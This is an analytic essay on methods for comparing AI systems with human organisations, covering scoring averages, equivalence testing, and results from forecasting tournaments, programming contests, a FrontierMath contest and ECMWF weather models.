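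The 16% is partly an artefact of how Fourati handled the zero. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so Fourati used a tiny positive number instead. A replacement a million times smaller would have given about 4%.

The right average depends on how much the parts of the work depend on each other. If an organisation handles separate problems and can give each one to whoever does it best, an AI's weak areas matter little, and the arithmetic mean may even understate its value. But when every part of a project has to succeed, the AI's weakest ability can make the whole project fail. If testers publish the score in each category, readers can combine the scores in the way that suits their own work.

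### Grading problems that no organisation can solve

If the best organisation already solves every problem in a test, an AI can outperform it only by being faster, cheaper or more polished. To find out whether the AI can solve harder problems, a tester has to set problems that the organisation can't solve, and then mark the answers.

Problems that no human organisation has solved are relatively easy to set. Many fields keep lists of them, and a tester can also start with an answer and build a problem from it. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two huge prime numbers, but recovering them from the product may be beyond anyone.

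Marking requires a way to check an answer without being able to find it. There are several partial solutions:

- Machine-checked proofs. If a competitor writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, software can verify every step, however difficult the proof was to find. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and most problems outside mathematics and programming have no formal statement.
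- Later events. The world eventually settles a forecast about an election or a war. But raw accuracy means little, because it depends on how hard the questions were. As the blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, testers can only match forecasters against one another.
- Physical trials. Engineers can build a battery and measure how long it lasts, even if nobody understands why the design works. Trials are slow and expensive, and for a drug or an aircraft they can be dangerous.

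Forecasts can take too long to resolve to be useful for testing. Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. One answered 7% and the other 8.8%, while a human expert said 5–10%. Nobody can score these answers for years, and even then a single outcome could hardly show whether 7% was better than 8.8%. Testers need many forecasts on questions that resolve soon, so their tests leave out much of the long-range planning that organisations do.

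None of these methods works well for advice on strategy or public policy, where nobody can test what the alternative would have done. A panel of experts could mark the answers, but experts may reject an answer because it is better than their own, just as people often rejected the correct move in the game puzzle that Amir and colleagues used. Such a panel would underrate an AI that had moved ahead of the organisation. Direct competition sometimes avoids this problem because the judge needs to know only the rules, as in chess.

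### The argument from unavoidable error

Some tasks may leave little room for anyone to outperform a good team. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Their argument has three steps:

1. Some tasks have a high unavoidable error, because what people are trying to predict or influence is partly random.
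2. On many of these tasks, trained people are already close to the limit.
3. Therefore, AI can't do much better than they do.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can far surpass people where human limitations such as speed matter a lot, as in chess, but they think few real-world cognitive tasks are like this. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

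The first premise is easy to illustrate with forecasts. A common measure of a forecast's error, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event's true probability is *q* and a team's forecast is *p*, the expected error is:

expected error = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

Only the second term depends on the forecast. If the true probability is 0.7 and the team says 0.6, the expected error is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A forecaster who gave the true probability would still have an expected error of 0.21, which is less than 5% lower.

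The second premise is much harder to establish, because an event's "true" probability depends on what a forecaster knows and can work out. Suppose a team gives some events a probability of 0.7, and 70% of them happen. Half of these events are of a kind that happens 95% of the time, and half are of a kind that happens 45% of the time. A forecaster who could tell the two kinds apart would have an average error of about 0.15, almost a third lower than the team's 0.21. The team's record would look the same whether or not such a forecaster was possible, so good human scores can't show that people are near the limit.

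If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, but it covers only accuracy. One of the AI forecasts of the rate of colds took five minutes and cost $8. An AI that matched a team's accuracy at that price would still outperform the team within most budgets.

An AI would refute the forecasting prediction if it clearly beat trained teams using ordinary tools on a large set of questions that events later settle. Both sides would need the same information and deadlines. A large gap would prove the second premise false for those questions, since no AI can beat people by much if they are already near the limit. In tests of persuasion, the people being persuaded must have something real to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise tests that only ask whether someone believes a claim, or that put only a £20 bonus at stake.

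Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their predictions need more precision. People have well-known minor weaknesses, such as overconfidence in forecasting and impatience in persuasion, and it isn't clear how large an AI lead due only to these weaknesses would have to be to count against the argument. Unless both sides agree on a number first, they can dispute whether a lead is meaningful.

Alexander also treats forecasting as the test case. The argument gains support if AI reaches the level of the best people and then stops improving, and it fails if AI goes far beyond them. Levelling off would be weaker evidence than a large lead, because AI could stall for other reasons, such as a lack of suitable training data. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, says both predictions are already false or soon will be. Contests between bots and human forecasters now provide much of the evidence.

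### Efficiency, the strictest standard

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more demanding standard than any kind of average. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient, relative to someone and within some domain, if it never makes a real error which that person can systematically predict. The definition has two parts:

- Epistemic efficiency concerns beliefs. An efficient agent may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but nobody could predict that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it would have made the same correction itself.
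- Instrumental efficiency concerns choices. The agent's plan always serves its own goals at least as well as the best plan the other person can think of.

Short-term share prices in busy markets come close to the first kind. They are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction. A strong chess program is an example of the second kind relative to an ordinary player. If it makes a strange move, the player should assume the move is good.

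For organisations, the standard requires that none can find an improvement on the system's choices. System C in the invented example beat the organisation on every problem, but it would fail this standard if the organisation could see how to raise one of C's 71-point designs to 80. Testers could show organisations the AI's plans, let them propose changes, and try both versions. One reliable improvement would prove the AI inefficient, though it could still be inefficient if the organisations found none.

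An efficient system should be expected to do at least as well as its rival, but it will not always win. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw because neither can improve on the other's moves.

Yudkowsky used the standard to argue that corporations are not superintelligences. A company's share price often jumps when it corrects a mistake that outsiders had recognised for years, such as keeping a bad chief executive. When a share is obviously too cheap, anyone can profit by buying it, which corrects the price. Outsiders can't profit in the same way by correcting a company's bad strategy, so the mistake can last. Very few companies even run internal prediction markets, where staff bet on outcomes and the prices combine what they know.

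Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* adds that companies are superhuman mainly at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little more than pick its best player, who would have lost to the world champion. The page describes corporate strategy as more like Go than aircraft design.

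The examples make a good case that companies are inefficient, but that alone doesn't show that they aren't superintelligent. Yudkowsky writes that an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain is almost surely superintelligent. This makes efficiency sufficient for superintelligence, but the argument about corporations works only if efficiency is necessary. One commenter on Arbital made this objection, noting that AI could be smarter than people in some ways, and matter a great deal, without being smarter in every way.

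A comment on the AI Impacts article on organisations repeated the corporations argument, and someone replied that efficiency is "a relative attribute, not an absolute one". They conceded that companies are probably inefficient relative to markets, which pool the knowledge of many more people, but argued that a future institution could still be efficient relative to the people trying to control it. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's definition, which is also relative.

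Even the best organisations make avoidable mistakes, so an AI could outperform all of them while still making some of its own. Efficiency is therefore too strict a test of whether AI outperforms organisations, although it suits the stronger claim that organisations have nothing left to add.

### When a test finds no significant difference

The AI's measured lead depends partly on which problems happen to be sampled, so a tester should report a range of plausible values for the lead as well as a single estimate. The AI passes a superiority test if the whole range, usually a 95% confidence interval, lies above zero. If it doesn't, the test has failed to show that the AI is better, which is different from showing that the two sides are equal.

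Failing to find a significant difference between two things doesn't show that they are equally good. In *The Task Space*, two versions of McGrath's scheme predicted how far groups would beat an average individual, with typical errors of 0.76 and 0.77. The difference was not significant, but its confidence interval ran from 0.137 in favour of one version to 0.123 in favour of the other, so either could have been better by about a sixth of that error. Similarly, Alexander calls people and bots a "statistical dead heat" after a contest of about 50 questions, but the results don't rule out that one is better than the other.

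To show equality, a tester needs an equivalence test. The tester first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then checks whether the whole interval lies within it on both sides of zero. With a margin of 3 points, four invented results would give these verdicts:

| AI's estimated lead | 95% interval | Is the AI better? | Are the two equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
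| 5 | 1 to 9 | Yes | Not shown |
| 1 | −8 to 10 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 0.5 | −1 to 2 | Not shown | Yes |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the AI is almost certainly better, but by too little to matter. A superiority test alone would report a win.

Showing equivalence takes a lot of evidence. Suppose the gap between the AI and the organisation varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95% confidence interval then extends about 39/√*n* points either side of the estimated gap, where *n* is the number of problems. With 20 problems, that is 9 points. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 170 problems, and even then the estimated gap would have to be exactly zero to show equivalence within 3 points. Few organisations would take on 170 hard problems for a test, so "no significant difference" will often mean only that the test was too small.

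A margin would also make Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction testable. If the whole interval for the AI's lead over a trained team lies above the margin, the prediction is wrong for that range of questions. If the whole interval lies below the margin, the prediction holds for the AI systems in the test. If the interval crosses the margin, the result is inconclusive, even if the lead differs significantly from zero.

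## Forecasting teams against forecasting bots

The most thoroughly argued comparison so far between AI systems and teams of people is in forecasting. Both can answer the same questions, and their answers can be checked against what happens. An AI model also can't have memorised the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting testable predictions from political and economic experts in the 1980s. The experts did barely better than random guessing, according to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock later identified a small group of people with real skill and called them superforecasters.

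Two projects now compare AI systems with forecasters of this kind. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which professionals and bots (AI systems built to forecast) answer the same questions at the same time. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters who answered a different set of questions in 2024. It is a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock.

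### Scoring one question

Suppose both sides forecast whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month. The professionals say 80% and the bots say 70%. Each side's Brier score is its squared error, so lower is better. Metaculus compares two sides directly with a head-to-head score:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

The probabilities are those each side gave to the outcome that occurred, and ln is the natural logarithm. A score of zero means the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

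| Outcome | Professionals' Brier score | Bots' Brier score | Head-to-head score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank cuts rates | 0.04 | 0.09 | −13.4 |
| The bank doesn't cut rates | 0.64 | 0.49 | +40.5 |

Over many such questions, the side whose forecasts are closer to the true probability scores higher, even if it wins fewer questions. If the true probability is 80%, the bots lose an average of 2.6 points per question. If it is 70%, they gain an average of 2.8 points, even though the professionals win 70% of the questions.

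This rule heavily penalises confident mistakes. If the bots had forecast a 99% chance of a cut and it hadn't come, they would have given the actual outcome a probability of 1%, against the professionals' 20%. Their score on that question would have been about −300, enough to lower their average over 100 questions by 3 points.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament that ran from January to April 2026, in which 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before mid-March. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, which Metaculus drew at random from each week's list.

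Metaculus chooses its professionals for their past accuracy on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. It formed the bot team by ranking the bots on the questions the professionals didn't answer and taking the top ten. Luck on the 99 shared questions therefore didn't affect who was on either team. A team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

The professionals could work as a real group. They had three days for each question, could see one another's forecasts and could discuss them in a comment section. The bots had only the last hour and a half of those three days, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from them. The bots were a nominal group, because Metaculus combined their forecasts afterwards.

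The bot team averaged −1.25 points per question (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). On a yes-or-no question, that is like giving the actual outcome a 79% chance where the professionals gave it 80%. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had averaged −20.03, which is like giving it 65% where the professionals gave it 80%.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
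| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published in December. The improvement between 2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be due to chance, but the further change between spring and summer could be. Neither 2026 tournament shows which side is better.

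The results do not prove a tie either. The spring result would pass an equivalence test only if a gap of nearly 5 points, roughly the difference between forecasts of 80% and 76%, counted as negligible. The gap between the teams varied from question to question, with a standard deviation of about 18 points. If the professionals' true lead were 1.25 points, Metaculus would need about 800 shared questions to have an even chance of detecting it.

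The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions. If each side were equally likely to win any question, the professionals would do that well in only about one in 200 tournaments. But the bots tended to win by larger margins, so the average scores were close. As in the interest-rate example, winning more questions doesn't make the professionals better forecasters.

The professionals looked stronger individually, with nine of the ten finishing above every bot on a combined leaderboard. But the leaderboard ranks by total points, which penalises bots that skip questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished 15th, although its average score on those 71 was higher than the averages of six professionals. By summer, only four of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

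Most of the professionals beat every bot in spring, but the two teams' scores were close, partly because combining forecasts helped the bots. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, about 3 points worse than the team of ten bots. The professionals may have had less to gain from a median because they had already seen one another's forecasts and could adjust their own.

The software around the models mattered too. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which search for news, give a model the same standard prompt several times and combine the answers. At least one of these bots had reached the top ten in each earlier tournament, but in spring 2026 the best of them came 18th, behind bots with more elaborate systems for research and forecasting. The result therefore applies to AI systems designed for forecasting, and a chatbot asked only for a probability would probably do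 worse. In November 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) put general models about six months behind the specialised systems.

### Why adding weaker bots hurt

In spring, teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Combining forecasts helps because some errors cancel out. The arithmetic is simplest for an average:

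squared error of the average forecast = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose one forecaster says 60%, another says 90%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. Their average forecast, 75%, has a squared error of 0.0625. The difference, 0.0225, is the variance of the two forecasts. A crowd can therefore beat its typical member without any discussion, as long as its members disagree.

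Weaker bots add disagreement, but they can add more error than the disagreement removes. Taking a median protects a team from one or two absurd forecasts, but not from a majority that errs in the same direction. If five strong bots give 84%, 86%, 88%, 90% and 92% to an event that then happens, their median is 88%. Adding six weaker bots with forecasts between 60% and 70% lowers the median to the highest of the weaker forecasts.

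Bots may also share mistakes because they use the same models. Metaculus surveyed the bots' makers, and nine of the ten highest-placed respondents (leaving out Metaculus's own bots) used GPT-5.4 for at least part of the final forecast. If GPT-5.4 misreads a question, the bots that depend on it may all be wrong. Metaculus suggests choosing strong bots with complementary skills instead of adding more bots from further down the leaderboard.

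### When the two sides answered different questions

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The best was from the company Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The institute said its results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

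Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest come from prediction websites, where people bet or vote on the probability of an event. The institute considers these market questions a better test of human-like judgement, because many concern one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median on the market questions, and the institute said no AI model had done so before.

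The superforecasters' questions from 2024 might have been harder or easier than the ones the AI systems answered later, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, traced the calculation for market questions through the benchmark's published code:

1. For each question, take the forecaster's Brier score and subtract the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecast was due.
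2. Average these differences. A result below zero means that the forecaster did better than the market.
3. Add the market's average Brier score across the whole pool of questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026.
4. Take the square root, subtract it from 1 and multiply by 100.

The result is called the Brier Index. Before any adjustment for difficulty, perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% to everything scores 50.

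The superforecasters' average Brier score on market questions was 0.0830, and the market's score on the same questions was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding 0.0769 to that difference gives an adjusted score of 0.0596, which converts to an index of 75.6. Cassi's system had an index of 76.6. The adjustment raised the superforecasters' index from about 71.2 because their questions were harder than average for the market. That increase of over 4 points is several times the gap between them and Cassi's system.

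The method works only if a forecaster's advantage over the market is about the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that it generally isn't, since the advantage is largest when the market is least certain. The flaw makes almost no difference here, because correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their expected adjusted score by only 0.0006.

Comparing scores from different dates is a more serious mistake. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that in April 2026 the superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August their index had dropped to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. The pool had come to include more questions that were hard for the market to predict, which raised the number added in the third step. Comparing an AI system's August index with the superforecasters' April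 index would therefore have underrated the AI.

By autumn, Harford reported overall scores of 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored just over 61. All of these scores are closer to what a coin toss would get than to a perfect score. These results are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about unavoidable error, but similar scores would also appear for a while if AI systems were on their way past the human level.

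### Whether the systems copy the market

On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecast is due. An AI system could score well by repeating that price, without any forecasting skill. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raised this problem in *Not So Fast* (July 2026), citing an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given.

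Dominus calculated that in August 2026, a forecaster who submitted the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did clearly better after allowing for the few that would look good by luck among so many.

Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest to beating the market. Dominus argues that these two deserve a separate test because other people had singled them out before the analysis. On that more generous test, both probably beat the market.

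For weaker systems, the price accounts for most of the score. ForecastBench runs its own basic models with and without the price. They typically scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored higher still.

Copying market prices can't explain the best results, however. A system that looked up the latest price on the day its forecast was due would have scored only 72.3, about 4 points below Cassi's score. The superforecasters also saw and used market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right". An organisation would consult the market too, so banning prices would make the test less realistic. It is better to report the score for copying alongside the others, which shows how much each side adds to the market price.

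### Old forecasts and missing teamwork

Good Judgment's main complaint is that ForecastBench compares steadily improving AI systems with a fixed set of human forecasts. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered the questions once, in July 2024. Adjusting for question difficulty doesn't show how well they would do now, when they might have more practice and better tools. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its current comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026.

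Professional forecasters currently compete against bots in Metaculus's tournaments. In July, Good Judgment cited the professionals' record as evidence for the human side, noting that they had led the bots in every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That was true of the results available then, but the spring results, which Metaculus published in September, show only a small lead that could easily be chance.

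Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas its own forecasters discuss questions and revise their answers as news arrives. It cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project, an earlier research programme, in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. Taking the median of their forecasts gives the benefit of averaging but not of discussion, in which one person can explain a fact that another had missed. ForecastBench may therefore underestimate what the same people could do as a team.

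A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compared one language model with the median forecast of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any particular member's. The reader wanted one model compared with one person, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people. This objection was reasonable for the early results, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which already combines the forecasts of several models. A crowd is also a better comparison than one person for a claim about organisations.

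Metaculus's tournaments partly address both complaints because they compare teams with teams and let the professionals discuss the questions. The bots still came within about a point of the professionals. However, the professionals may not have discussed every question, and ten people who leave comments are less of a team than a group that has divided up the research.

Good Judgment argues that many of ForecastBench's market questions are about looking up data. Its examples include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where there is little data to look up.

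Fast research is still an advantage on questions that people care about. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes its system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take a person a week. But a system could lead entirely because of such research and still be poor at judging a crisis with no precedent. Good Judgment, which has a commercial reason to favour its superforecasters, says that AI hasn't equalled them in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small.

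### Interest-rate decisions

The *Financial Times* ran a narrower test in 2026, comparing forecasts of decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from an AI system, the financial markets and superforecasters. According to Good Judgment, the AI did about as well as the market but no better, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. The newspaper concluded that the AI lacked the judgement to see where the market was wrong.

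Superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than futures prices in 2024–2025, according to an earlier *Financial Times* analysis quoted in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*. Futures are contracts whose prices reflect what traders expect. Before the September 2025 meeting, which ended in a rate cut, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's probability stayed in the low 90s and the AI's dipped below 90%.

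This is the best evidence that an established forecasting group can still beat AI, because these superforecasters work together and update their forecasts as they normally do. But the evidence is limited. The Federal Reserve usually meets eight times a year, so a test that starts in November 2024 covers at most about 14 decisions. The 30% figure compares superforecasters with the market, not with the AI. And a forecast of 100% gets the best possible score if the event happens and the worst if it doesn't, so one correct forecast can't show whether that much confidence was justified.

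The AI also made its forecasts after the meetings had taken place, though the testers tried to stop it from using later information. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of earlier studies, urges caution about such tests. In one of them, a language model appeared to beat a human crowd on 177 questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. Its lead depended on a statistical correction that the researchers didn't apply to the crowd, and without that correction the model scored 0.0999. Later information may also have reached the model through articles with the wrong dates. A leak of this kind in the interest-rate test would have helped the AI, so it couldn't explain why the AI failed to beat the market.

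### What forecasting organisations do besides answer questions

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best bots now forecast about as accurately as ten carefully chosen professionals who can confer. Bots are also far faster. Alexander writes that a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A customer who wants an ordinary forecast quickly may therefore already be better off with a bot, even if the professionals are slightly more accurate.

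A forecasting organisation also has to decide which questions to ask. A government official may worry about a neighbouring country without knowing whether to ask about its elections, its army or its bank reserves. In Metaculus's tournaments and on ForecastBench, the organisers write or select the questions, so the scores don't measure how well teams or bots identify the important ones.

Clients often need to know what would happen if they acted differently. A conditional forecast might give the chance of a stock market crash if a particular party wins the next election. Alexander lists such forecasts among the tests researchers still need to run on AI.

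Some of the value of forecasting comes from the process of making the forecasts, and accuracy scores don't measure that value. Harford compares an organisation that lets AI make its forecasts to a student who lets AI write an essay. In a good planning exercise, experts and decision-makers have to think through possible futures together, which may leave them better prepared for events that nobody predicted.

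Unlike a full trial, the contests also don't compare professionals who use AI with professionals who don't, or test whether a professional who edits a bot's forecast improves it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recommends combining superforecasters and AI. That may be right, but in many other experiments people worsened the decisions of an AI that outperformed them.

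Good Judgment has suggested a contest closer to what its forecasters do for clients. Public and private decision-makers would nominate the topics, the questions would cover different time horizons, and people and AI systems would update their forecasts in public as events unfolded. The contest would still leave out an organisation's private information. For example, a company forecasting its own sales knows which customers have complained and which factory is behind schedule, information that rival forecasters, human or AI, would lack.

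## Where AI has met teams, agencies and research communities

Outside forecasting tournaments, AI systems have also competed with human groups ranging from three students sharing a computer to the whole mathematical profession. Small teams are easy to test under controlled conditions but do not represent organisations well. Large groups are more relevant opponents, but it is hard to determine what resources they used on a problem or, for a profession, who belonged to it.

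### Volunteers with twelve minutes

The most lopsided win for AI is in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026). The researchers gave 114 human teams and many AI teams problems such as reducing plastic waste, keeping employees from leaving and coping with a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". Each team had three or six members and had to submit one idea per problem. Five people rated the ideas without knowing whether humans or AI had produced them, and the researchers multiplied novelty by usefulness to get a creativity score.

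| | AI teams | Human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 4,541 | 341 |
| Novelty | 0.532 | 0.309 |
| Usefulness | 0.583 | 0.569 |
| Creativity | 0.297 | 0.151 |

The AI ideas scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on creativity than the human ideas. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen AI idea scores higher than a randomly chosen human one about 86% of the time. The AI ideas led because they were more novel; they were about as useful as the human ones.

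The researchers recruited the 462 human participants through university mailing lists and a business school's volunteer pool. Their average age was 28, more than half were students, and only 11% had full-time jobs. They received £15 for about an hour and had up to 12 minutes per problem, so a team of three spent at most 36 person-minutes on each. A packaging company that had spent a month on plastic waste would have been a much stronger opponent.

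Teamwork also explains less of the result than the title suggests. Single agents scored between 0.253 and 0.306, far above the human teams. With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, one agent scored 0.253 and the best kind of team scored 0.298, so a single agent already had about two thirds of that team's lead over people. GPT-4.1 teams whose agents rated one another's ideas but didn't discuss them scored 0.212, less than one agent. Hu and colleagues chose the best kind of team after seeing the scores, so luck may have inflated its advantage.

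The best AI idea scored 0.77 and the best human idea 0.48, but there were 13 times as many AI ideas, which made an exceptional one more likely. Comparing the top 5% of each side's ideas largely removes this advantage, and AI still led by 0.53 to 0.37.

Before the rating, GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea in about 100 words of plain prose. This made it harder for the raters to recognise AI writing, but it could also have dropped details or tidied up vague suggestions. The raters judged how useful each idea sounded, and nobody tested the ideas.

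### University programming teams

Teams in the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) are more skilled opponents. Each team of three students shares one computer for five hours and earns credit only for fully correct programs. The finalists have practised together and beaten other universities to qualify. In September 2025, 139 teams attempted 12 new problems at the World Finals in Baku, and two AI companies entered systems alongside them.

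| Competitor | Problems solved (of 12) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's system | 12 |
| Best university team | 11 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 |

*Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that Gemini would have come second in the contest. It also solved Problem C, which no university team solved. The task was to fill a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible through a network of ducts that could be open, closed or partly open. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority, worked out the best flow for any given set of priorities, and then searched for the priorities that constrained the flow most.

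The best university team solved 11 problems and no team solved Problem C, so the best team must have solved every problem that any of the 139 teams did. OpenAI solved 12, more than all the teams solved between them, which is a much higher bar than most human baselines set.

The AI systems and the students both had five hours, but their resources were unequal, and Gemini started ten minutes late. Several Gemini agents each proposed solutions, ran code and built on one another's attempts, while the students had to take turns at a keyboard. OpenAI combined GPT-5 with an experimental model, which also chose what to submit. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the system solved 11 problems on the first submission and needed nine submissions for the hardest. Another OpenAI researcher said it could run code but had no internet access. The contest's organisers confirmed that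 Gemini's solutions were correct, but Lin and Cheng note that this confirmation did not cover the system or process behind them.

The ICPC, a programming contest for teams, has no 2026 result yet. The next finals were planned for November 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC*), but ICPC now lists them for April 2027. AI's programming victories in 2026 came against individuals. OpenAI's system beat every human finalist at AtCoder, a leading programming contest (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*). At the International Olympiad in Informatics, where school students compete alone, another AI system scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best contestant scored 498.27 (Ginsburg (2026), *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*).

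Ginsburg also shows how much extra computation can matter. On the 2025 olympiad's problems, a smaller model scored 291, far below the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. The same model scored 468 when a program let it repeatedly write, test and refine its solutions. Giving both sides the same five hours doesn't control for differences in computation.

### Mathematicians at MIT

In 2025, Epoch AI held a contest on problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 questions that range from late undergraduate level to ones that leading mathematicians find hard. About 40 strong students and specialists formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could use the internet but not generative AI. The opponent was o4-mini, an OpenAI model. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives several human scores, which lead to different verdicts:

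| Competitor | Share solved | Problems solved (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 4.4 |
| o4-mini | 22% | 5 |
| Best teams | 26% | 6 |
| At least one of the eight teams | 35% | 8 |

The AI solved more problems than the average team but one fewer than the best. With only 23 problems, neither difference is conclusive. The AI also solved none of the problems that all eight teams missed, unlike Gemini and OpenAI's system at the ICPC.

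Most of the advanced problems were in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics or number theory, and no team had specialists in all four. A mathematics institute could have assigned a specialist to each problem. The 35% figure partly makes up for this by pooling everyone's expertise, but it also gives the humans up to eight attempts at each problem, while o4-mini had one. Epoch AI thought a fair human score for the contest was probably 20–30%.

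A team of five also had only 22.5 working hours, less than one hour per problem. The AI took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on their favourite. More time would probably have helped the teams more than the AI.

The contest also shows that extending a result to other problems is risky. When Epoch AI reweighted the scores to match the mix of difficulty in the full benchmark, the average team's score rose to about 30%. But the same method gave o4-mini an estimated score of 37% on the full benchmark, where it had actually scored 19%. The easier contest problems were probably not typical of their difficulty level, so the adjusted human score is unreliable too.

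### The weather centre that adopted its rival

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has decades of records, specialist staff and a supercomputer. Its main forecasting system uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change from its current state. AI weather models instead learn from past weather how one state tends to lead to the next.

The best organisation is unusually easy to identify in weather forecasting, because weather services forecast the same events and compare their results. Kocsis and Baran (2026) say in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* that forecasters consider the centre's physics system the gold standard. But the centre's own advisers noted that it does not lead on some surface measurements, particularly short-range rainfall.

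By 2023, models from Huawei, Google DeepMind and Nvidia had come close to the centre's single forecasts using a tiny fraction of the computing power. The centre then built its own AI system and began issuing official AI forecasts in February 2025. That July it added an AI ensemble, a set of 51 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions and so show how uncertain the weather is.

In *Forecast performance 2025*, the centre's yearly review, Haiden and Chevallier found that the AI system was more accurate than the physics system on most measures. Its errors in forecasts several days ahead were typically 5–15% smaller. Its rainfall forecasts were as accurate as those the physics system made half a day to a day later. It was also better at predicting where tropical cyclones would go, but worse at predicting how strong they would be. The physics system was still being improved, and its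 ensemble had just received its largest single improvement for the upper atmosphere since 2011.

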